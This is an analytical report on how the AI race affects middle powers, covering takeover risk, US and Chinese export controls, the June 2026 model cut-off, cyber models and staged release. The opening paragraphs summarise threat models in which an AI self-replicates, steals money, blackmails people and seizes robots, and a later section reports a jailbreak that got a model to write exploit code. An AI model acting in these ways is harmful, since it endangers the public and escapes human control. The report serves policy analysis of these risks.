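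Such a system would have no reason to stay in the country that built it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that copies itself to data centres in different places, steals money as North Korean hackers do, and blackmails people who get in its way. In their worst case, it takes over robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the possibility that the AI sends copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and promises to help them dominate the world. An outside country could therefore unwittingly help the AI as well as be harmed by it.

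Even in the less extreme cases, outside countries would struggle to respond. Kenya's government, for example, can't inspect a model before an American or Chinese company trains it, and may learn of a failure only when the country's banks or phone networks stop working. Disconnecting from the internet might limit the damage from a weak system, though at great economic cost, but it would offer little protection from a system that could make new pathogens.

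Ending the race between the United States and China wouldn't remove this danger. A survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects aiming for artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects lack the compute to compete today. But as methods improve, more of them could build dangerous systems, so slowing the two countries would mainly delay the danger.

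Experts disagree widely about how likely a takeover is. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI could seek power and fail, so this figure doesn't estimate the chance of a takeover. On a separate question that came closer to doing so, the median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

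In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* reports that the two groups spent months trying to persuade each other but their estimates did not converge, which puzzled the organisers. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, so its figures are weak evidence of how either group would judge today's systems.

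None of these surveys included a question about how much of the risk comes from racing. But even the lowest estimate, from the superforecasters, is more than a thousand times the risk Arthur Compton would accept during the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues report that his limit was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. An outside country can object to a risk of this size without believing the higher estimates, especially when it has no say in whether to take it.

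### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that can neither win the race nor stop it might ally with one superpower and hope for the best. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy the Vassal's Wager. For it to pay off, all of the following must happen:

- The ally's patron builds overwhelmingly powerful AI before its rivals do.
- The patron avoids a devastating war with those rivals.
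- The patron keeps control of its AI.
- The patron respects the ally's sovereignty afterwards, although nobody could force it to.

A bet on a patron can have poor odds even if each condition for its success is fairly likely. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that the patron has a 50% chance of winning, that there is an 80% chance that the race doesn't lead to war, and that the winner has an 80% chance of keeping control. If the patron would then respect its ally's independence 70% of the time, the bet succeeds in only about 22% of cases.

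War or loss of control would hurt neutral countries too. In this example, the race has a 64% chance of avoiding both. If either winner would respect a neutral country's independence half the time, a neutral country has a 32% chance of keeping its independence. If the rival superpower, after winning, would spare its enemy's ally 20% of the time, the ally's chance is about 29%, slightly worse than if it had stayed neutral. The alliance would match neutrality's 32% if it raised the patron's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but few countries could make that much difference.

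Real allies such as Japan and Poland already get military protection from the United States, whatever happens with superintelligence, and they have good reasons to expect better treatment from Washington than from Beijing or Moscow. In the example, an alliance is better than neutrality if the patron would respect its ally's independence 90% of the time. But the ally has to be that confident about every future government of the patron. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in the United States, and a dictator might not keep the country's promises to its allies.

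An ally may also encourage its patron to rush, as in the worked game. It could instead use any leverage it has to demand more caution. But Amadori, Alfour and their co-authors expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years, so even Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea may not keep their leverage for long.

Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten war over dangerous AI, but such threats would be hard to believe. AI improves gradually, so it would be unclear when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to trigger the threat, and carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. Countries that supply the leaders can at least start with a smaller step, such as delaying a shipment, while the leaders still need their products.

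## What happens when a leading state restricts access to its AI?

The AI leaders can withhold AI from other countries, just as the countries that supply them can withhold machines and chips. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreigners from two of the world's most capable models, and one of them was unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks. Later that year, the United States and China extended their export controls in ways that affect countries outside the race.

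### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, in April 2026. It offered early access to selected cybersecurity defenders, at first mostly American companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI in the spotlight* (Rieger and Soltys, 2026) reports that by early June Anthropic had widened access to a few foreign governments, including Canada's.

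On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same new model. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on sale to the public. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the Trump administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic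 could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more requests that are harmless. Foreign Glasswing partners, and some American ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5.

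Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and a share of its compute for joint research. It announced no similar commitments to other governments.

The direct harm to foreign users was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it, and users still had Anthropic's older models. A sudden ban on a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would do far more damage.

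### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, although officials had apparently made a similar request to Anthropic weeks earlier.

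OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies a preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including "global partners who need them". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared a general release for 9 July after further tests. The delay lasted about two weeks.

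### The legal basis

The government published neither its order to Anthropic nor the legal grounds for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent many of these "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but had never used one so broadly.

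An executive order that President Trump had signed earlier in June was much less restrictive. It invited companies to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly avoided a licensing system. Nothing in the order would have given a foreign company reason to expect the ban that followed within days.

The rules are not much clearer now. The Biden administration created an export category for the weights of some AI models, but the Trump administration formally abolished it in November 2026. If Washington wanted to cut off a model again, it might have to send another private letter, which foreign customers could not read beforehand or easily challenge.

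### How other governments reacted

The restrictions applied to American allies too. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). At the G7 summit in Evian the following week, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, threatened to stop buying American models if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight.

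Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron and other G7 leaders discussed with the heads of AI companies how to make the best models available through "trusted partners". That would have helped France but not necessarily Kenya, which was less likely to be counted as a trusted partner.

The European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). Politicians who usually disagree responded to the order by calling for Europe to control its own AI, including the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the nationalists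 Jordan Bardella of France and Geert Wilders of the Netherlands (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting foreigners off from digital services was becoming normal. In Canada, Aidan Gomez called the order a "massive wake-up call", though he had a commercial interest in saying so because he co-founded Cohere, which develops AI models there.

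There is little sign that any of these protests shortened the ban. The controls ended after Anthropic and the Commerce Department agreed on new safeguards, in talks that included no foreign government.

### Was this a cost of the race?

The government's stated reason for the order would apply even without a rival. If only one company in the world built AI, criminals would still want a model that finds security flaws, and that company's safeguards would still have gaps.

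Officials were also thinking about rival states. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reports that Amazon's findings made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. The administration wanted American intelligence agencies to find threats before hostile governments could use GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. When the controls on Anthropic's models ended, Lutnick said the work with the company would "strengthen America’s leadership in AI" (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

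The order was badly designed for either purpose. It didn't need to cover Britain and Canada to target China, and it left out American criminals. The most likely explanation is that export law gave the Commerce Department a quick way to restrict foreigners but no similar power over Americans. The limits on GPT-5.6, which relied on OpenAI's cooperation, applied to Americans too.

Some observers suspected that the order to Anthropic was motivated by a grudge, because in February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The request to OpenAI makes a grudge less plausible as the whole explanation, though it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

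The race may have contributed more by speeding up AI development. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Agencies would have had longer to prepare if AI had improved more slowly, and competition between companies is probably one reason it improved so fast. The episode is therefore better evidence that fast development harms outside countries than that rivalry with China does.

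### Leicht's argument that access will become selective

A month before the order, the policy writer Anton Leicht had predicted in *Cut Off* that many countries would soon lose easy access to the best AI. He gave three reasons.

Security is one reason to restrict access. A developer with a dangerous new model has good reason to give it to defenders first, and Leicht expected the US government to turn this practice into a rule. Intelligence agencies might also want to use the flaws that a model finds before anyone repairs them. Distillation gives developers a commercial reason to be selective. If rivals can copy a model's abilities within six months, its developer has only that long to earn back what it spent on research. It will therefore check its customers more strictly and may refuse some countries.

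Compute is also scarce. Microsoft can sell another software licence at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could be serving someone else. Leicht accepts that a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. But the best models have become more expensive to use, and a company or army that competes with others may need the best. When developers can't serve everyone, they have less reason to court foreign buyers, and the US government may insist that American firms come first.

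The third reason is politics. Once the US government decides who gets a model, it can use that power in unrelated disputes. Leicht points out that the Trump administration has threatened to withhold intelligence to win trade negotiations. A country might similarly lose access to AI in a trade dispute over its food standards.

Leicht expected future models to reach people in roughly this order:

1. American security agencies.
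2. Trusted defenders, most of them American companies.
3. Firms that pass strict identity and security checks.
4. Everyone else, a few months later and often only through limited products such as a chatbot.

The events of June fit this order well. The government examined GPT-5.6 first, then approved companies tried it, and then the public got access. American organisations also got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones did. But the public waited only weeks, and Fable 5 returned with full access for foreign software developers. If delays stay this short, most countries will hardly notice them.

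The episode is weaker evidence about scarce compute. When Fable 5 returned, most subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay extra for it. These limits suggest that Anthropic was short of chips, but they applied to Americans and foreigners alike.

Leicht's reasons also depend on the race to different degrees. A developer without competitors would have little to fear from distillation, but it would still need to keep dangerous models from criminals. It might also ration access more harshly, because customers would have no other supplier.

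### Can restrictions last?

A ban achieves little if foreigners can get the same abilities elsewhere. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that all of them could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, China's Kimi K2.7 and several of Anthropic's own weaker models. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the ban lifted, but CyberScoop also reports that the abilities Amazon described were by all accounts not cutting-edge.

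Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that Washington's attempt to restrict AI exports repeats earlier mistakes. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written a widely shared encryption program. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls because it could not contain published mathematics. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on hacking software. Its definitions also covered the tools that security researchers use to test networks, and the Commerce Department had to withdraw its proposed rule. Cody accepts that controls on chips and chip-making machines have slowed China but thinks software is different, because anyone can send a file across a border in seconds.

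The comparison with encryption works for open-weight and stolen models, but less well for Fable 5. Zimmermann's program was already on people's own computers, whereas Fable 5 ran on machines that Anthropic controlled, and the company switched it off the day it received the order. The ban cut foreigners off from Fable 5 completely, but they could still get the abilities described in Amazon's report from other companies.

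Mythos 5 is a harder case, because Anthropic says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Cody cites a British government test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier version of Mythos succeeded more often. A ban on a model like this could matter until competitors caught up. Barry estimates that the best open-weight models take six months or more to catch up in cyber ability.

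Companies also have a commercial reason to resist restrictions, because repeatedly cutting off foreign customers would drive those customers to rivals, possibly Chinese ones. In June, Anthropic had annualized revenue of nearly $47 billion and was preparing to sell shares. DW reports that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the ban.

Leicht would answer that a company short of chips can sell the same capacity to Americans instead. That may be true for a few months, but developers and their investors are paying for data centres that will operate for years, and they will probably want customers from as many countries as possible. The commercial argument is weaker because companies don't have the final say. Anthropic opposed the order but obeyed it within hours.

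### Chips in third countries

Governments can also restrict the chips and technology that other countries need to run AI themselves. The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, a month after China proposed controls on its own AI technology.

| | US rule, in force from 19 November 2026 | China's draft list, published 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed | Advanced chips for data centres anywhere that provide significant compute to Chinese companies; most advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Transfer abroad of the technology behind China's most powerful models and agents, including running unpublished models on foreign machines |
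| Banned | Nothing outright | Export of models trained on China's "core data" and of powerful agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Exempt | In the five named countries, chips for companies with American headquarters | Use through websites, apps and online interfaces; technology already published |

Since 2023, the United States has required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices are, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But a Chinese lab could still rent chips owned by, say, a Malaysian company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says a new rule on remote access is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls this way.

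The American rule on remote access to GPUs applies when a seller knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power in American export law. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small cluster by frontier standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres linked into one system count together. Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Companies from the other countries under an American arms embargo face the same restriction.

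The rule affects companies in the five named countries even if they have no Chinese customers. Washington added these countries because it suspects that chips sent there end up in China. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips to serve local hospitals now needs an American licence, while an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without one, as long as the chip seller reports the sale. As a result, American companies will probably control more of these countries' compute, which would make the countries more vulnerable to a cut-off like the one in June.

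In one respect, Malaysia now has no better access than China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US government would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. Christopher Padilla, who ran American export controls under President George W. Bush, complained in a post quoted by CyberScoop that the agency that stopped Fable 5 was letting high-end chips go to China "in exchange for a cut of the take".

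Unlike the June order, the November rule is clearly a harm caused by the race, since without a Chinese rival the US government would have little reason to care who rented chips in Malaysia. Local customers might gain something if Chinese tenants leave and data centres have to replace them. But if Chinese labs became weaker, their open-weight models would also be weaker for everyone who uses them.

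### China's draft list

China has proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the government calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country. The commerce ministry also wants to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That concern would be reasonable even if there were no race. Other parts of the list protect advanced chip designs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These look more like an attempt to keep an advantage.

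A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions, as Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away, China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World*, explains:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten best in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The controls exempt technology that is already public, so they would not affect the published versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

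A bank in Jakarta that wanted to use ERNIE 5.0 could send requests to Baidu over the internet without a licence. If it wanted a copy on its own machines, perhaps to keep customers' data in Indonesia, Baidu would probably need Beijing's permission. The exemption therefore favours the kind of access that a government can most easily cut off later. An open-weight model that the bank had already downloaded would be safer.

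China has also made it harder for start-ups to use another country as neutral ground. Manus, which developed its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. Rong thinks the case helped bring about the new controls. Singapore might find it harder to attract such companies if moving there doesn't free them from Chinese control.

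For most outside countries, the main question is whether Chinese labs will keep publishing their best models. The exemption protects models that are already public, but a lab may need a licence to publish a new one. The ministry promises a simpler procedure for open-source exports. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies while the government prepares the final list. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites an announcement, made within a week by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that both companies had registered and could publish and license their models abroad.

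## How does the race affect other countries' cybersecurity?

Banks, hospitals and power companies around the world run much of the same software. An AI model that can find flaws in it could protect or endanger every country, depending on who uses it first. Developers have therefore given their best cyber models to selected defenders before anyone else. Rivals then build models with similar abilities, and eventually someone publishes one with open weights, which criminals can download. A country whose defenders didn't get early access has less time to repair its systems before that happens.

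Competition shortens the time defenders have to repair their systems before a developer releases a dangerous model. A developer without rivals could keep the model private until defenders had finished, although it might also have less reason to share the model with foreigners.

### Who got Mythos, and when

Anthropic says its Mythos model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. When it announced Mythos and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It wanted to give defenders a head start.

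Fortune (2026) reports that the first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) adds that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had access, and that the institute tested the model and published the results. By early June Anthropic had also offered access to the EU, but most other governments and central banks had none.

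OpenAI released its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a similar way shortly after Mythos. It offered "trusted access" to defenders whose identity it had verified, and decided to give the European Commission access too. It took the same approach with its Astra model in September. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but judged that the model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, so it at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

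On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, organisations will have had very different amounts of time to use Mythos before that happens:

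| Organisation | If rivals catch up in December 2026 | If rivals catch up in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partner since April | 8 months | 14 months |
| Glasswing partner since June | 6 months | 12 months |
| No access to Mythos | None | None |

An organisation without Mythos can still install the patches that partners make and search its own software with weaker, publicly available models. But Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

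Anthropic chose the new partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a scarce model, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. An attack could shut down every hospital in Jamaica and still affect fewer than 3 million people.

The US government also influences who gets access. In June, it barred all foreigners from the next version of Mythos. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use such models. At the summit in Ankara, the allies voiced their disagreements about this only in private.

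### Attacks since September

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and cyberdefence within months. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning about hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell AI tools for cyberdefence, so they had both inside knowledge and a commercial interest in the warning.

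On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes what the agency blamed on AI and what it did not:

- Attackers were using AI agents to work faster, more cheaply, more persistently and on a larger scale.
- They combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers.
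- The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.
- Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency had seen.

Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to compromise the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Other organisations, including McDonald's Japan, also disclosed breaches in November 2026, but these were not necessarily carried out with AI.

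The phrase "marked rise" doesn't specify the number of attacks or the damage they did. Because the new tools are noisy, and therefore easy to detect, part of the rise may come from defenders noticing more of the attacks.

These attacks are weaker evidence of the timing problem than they seem. If criminals had caught up with Mythos, they would probably be exploiting large numbers of newly discovered flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. So far, AI seems mainly to have made it easier to attack organisations that neglect basic security, and poorer countries are likely to have more of these organisations.

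Open-weight models contribute to this harm, and the race is partly responsible, because labs that are behind publish their models to win users. But a bank in Nairobi can use the same models to check its own systems without permission from Anthropic or the US government. Restricting open models also wouldn't stop the illegal resellers.

It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

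The more advanced danger is probably close. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. A large bank might manage that, but a district hospital with one computer technician probably could not.

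### Weaknesses in cryptography

Other countries learned from a joint statement on 5 December that AI had also found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

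The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods that use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. The companies called for a faster move to these standards and plan to finish their own move by mid-2027.

Other people learned of the discoveries in stages:

1. The companies told the US government "promptly", on a date they have not given.
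2. The NCSC heard from its American partner through classified channels, also on an undisclosed date.
3. The public learned on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption "currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move at once.
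4. The NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid.

The companies haven't named any algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, so outsiders can't tell how long the US government knew before its allies did.

EU governments were in a worse position than Britain. Politico, as relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, reported that European officials were trying to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information, much as they had after Mythos was announced. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europe to keep getting the most important information late, and wondered whether anyone would ever publish the details.

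Secrecy also caused problems for people who were in no danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the US government and the two companies coordinated their statements.

There is good reason to withhold the details. In July, Anthropic published weaknesses that Mythos had found in HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and in a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that neither finding affected any system in use. The December findings do affect systems in use, so publishing the methods could help attackers before anyone has moved to safer encryption.

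The immediate danger also seems small. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. Martin (2026) quotes him calling the threat "the domain of national security" in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Johnson (2026) also concludes that encryption isn't about to collapse in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

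This is only partly reassuring for an outside government, because a national security threat is a threat from other states. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones. It could use such a discovery to read other countries' messages until they changed their encryption. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but a government that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't rule it out or decide which systems to replace first.

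AI labs reportedly told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with more compute (Constantin, 2026, citing Axios). Few countries outside the leading group have enough compute to check this claim. The Axios report also likened the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

AI would probably have found these weaknesses without a race, since they have always existed, but the race affects how soon others will find them too. The joint statement noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a strong argument for looking for weaknesses early, but not for telling only one government about them.

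### Does staged release protect everyone?

The best defence of Project Glasswing is that fixes to shared software reach all its users. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows and fixes it, a school in Peru that runs Windows gets the fix too. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals would already have been searching for the flaw while the school waited for the fix.

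There is good evidence that the programme found many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. AI models other than Mythos may deserve part of the credit.

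A software flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Giving Mythos to more countries would not necessarily speed up this work, and could add to the backlog if they all reported the same flaws to the same few programmers.

People also have to install the fixes. In 2017 a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and damaged more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Publishing a fix also alerts attackers to the flaw in older versions, so it can increase the danger for anyone slow to update.

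Staged release gives the least protection to software that only one country uses. For example, a tax office in Nairobi may depend on a program written by a local contractor, and no Glasswing partner has a reason to examine that program. The office needs access to a capable model, or help from someone who has it, before attackers get a similar model.

Encryption upgrades also reach some systems more easily than others. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Old payment terminals and government databases are harder to change, and even Britain allows until the end of 2030 for its most important systems.

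For most countries, staged release is therefore much better than giving everyone a model like Mythos on the same day. But this doesn't justify every choice about who gets access first. More national cybersecurity agencies could have joined early and checked local software that American companies will never look at. Each additional agency would bring some risk of a leak, so they should be chosen carefully, but that risk hardly justifies leaving out most of the world.

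### What middle powers can do

Chatham House sees two options for middle powers worried about cyberattacks. They can align with the United States or China, offering a leading company public data, energy or favourable treatment in exchange for access to its models. Or they can coordinate with each other.

Other countries have a reason to align with one of the two leaders, since the next advance in cyber ability will probably come from one of them. But alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and hosting a company's data centres does little for cyber defence. Nine days after Chatham House published this advice, the United States imposed its ban without exempting even Britain, which supports Chatham House's caution.

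Chatham House prefers coordination. An existing network for sharing information about AI risks includes the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and, nominally, the United States. Its members could warn each other of threats and set up cross-border rapid response teams. They could also negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies want customers to trust them and would also suffer from widespread disruption. Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private channels for emergencies.

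Competition between AI companies may help other countries get access to cyber models. By early June, both Anthropic and OpenAI had offered the EU access to theirs, and a single supplier might have felt less pressure to do so.

Coordinating through a network lets members share warnings, but it can't give them a model that only American companies have. It also depends on the best-informed members being free to share what they know. In December Britain knew more than the EU did, but Whitehouse would not identify the weak algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

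## Do other countries gain or lose economically from the competition?

The AI race gradually changes what other countries pay for AI and what foreigners will pay for their work. Nearly every country outside the leading group buys AI, so nearly all of them gain when rival suppliers cut their prices. But cheap AI also competes with the Filipino, Indian and Kenyan workers who answer phones, write software and label data for foreign companies.

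### How rivals and open models lower the price

Suppose a bank in Nairobi saves $1 each time a frontier model answers a customer's question. If only one company sold such a model, it could charge almost the full dollar. Now suppose the bank could instead run a slightly worse open-weight model that saves 90 cents per question and costs 5 cents to run. The bank would gain 85 cents per question from the open model, so it would pay at most 15 cents for the frontier one.

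That limit is the cost of running the open model (5 cents) plus the frontier premium, measured in money (10 cents). If the open model saved the bank only 30 cents, the frontier company could charge up to 75 cents. A good open model therefore helps even customers who never use it. A second frontier company would push the price down further, towards the cost of running the models.

Actual prices fit this account fairly well. Chinese labs that publish their models sometimes charge less than a tenth of what American companies do. But the best models have become more expensive to use, so the savings are greatest on work that weaker models can do.

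Buyers can also adapt open models, which may matter more to poor countries than the price. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries. With an open model, local developers can correct such a fault. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION aim to build AI that is better suited to local languages and needs.

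This alternative may not last. The World Bank finds that the share of new notable models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, and chip controls that slow Chinese labs would weaken the best remaining open models.

### Who keeps the value?

A power company sells electricity to a bakery, but the bakery keeps most of what the bread earns. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this idea to AI. It concerns the surplus, which is the value a technology creates beyond the cost of providing it. The argument has two steps:

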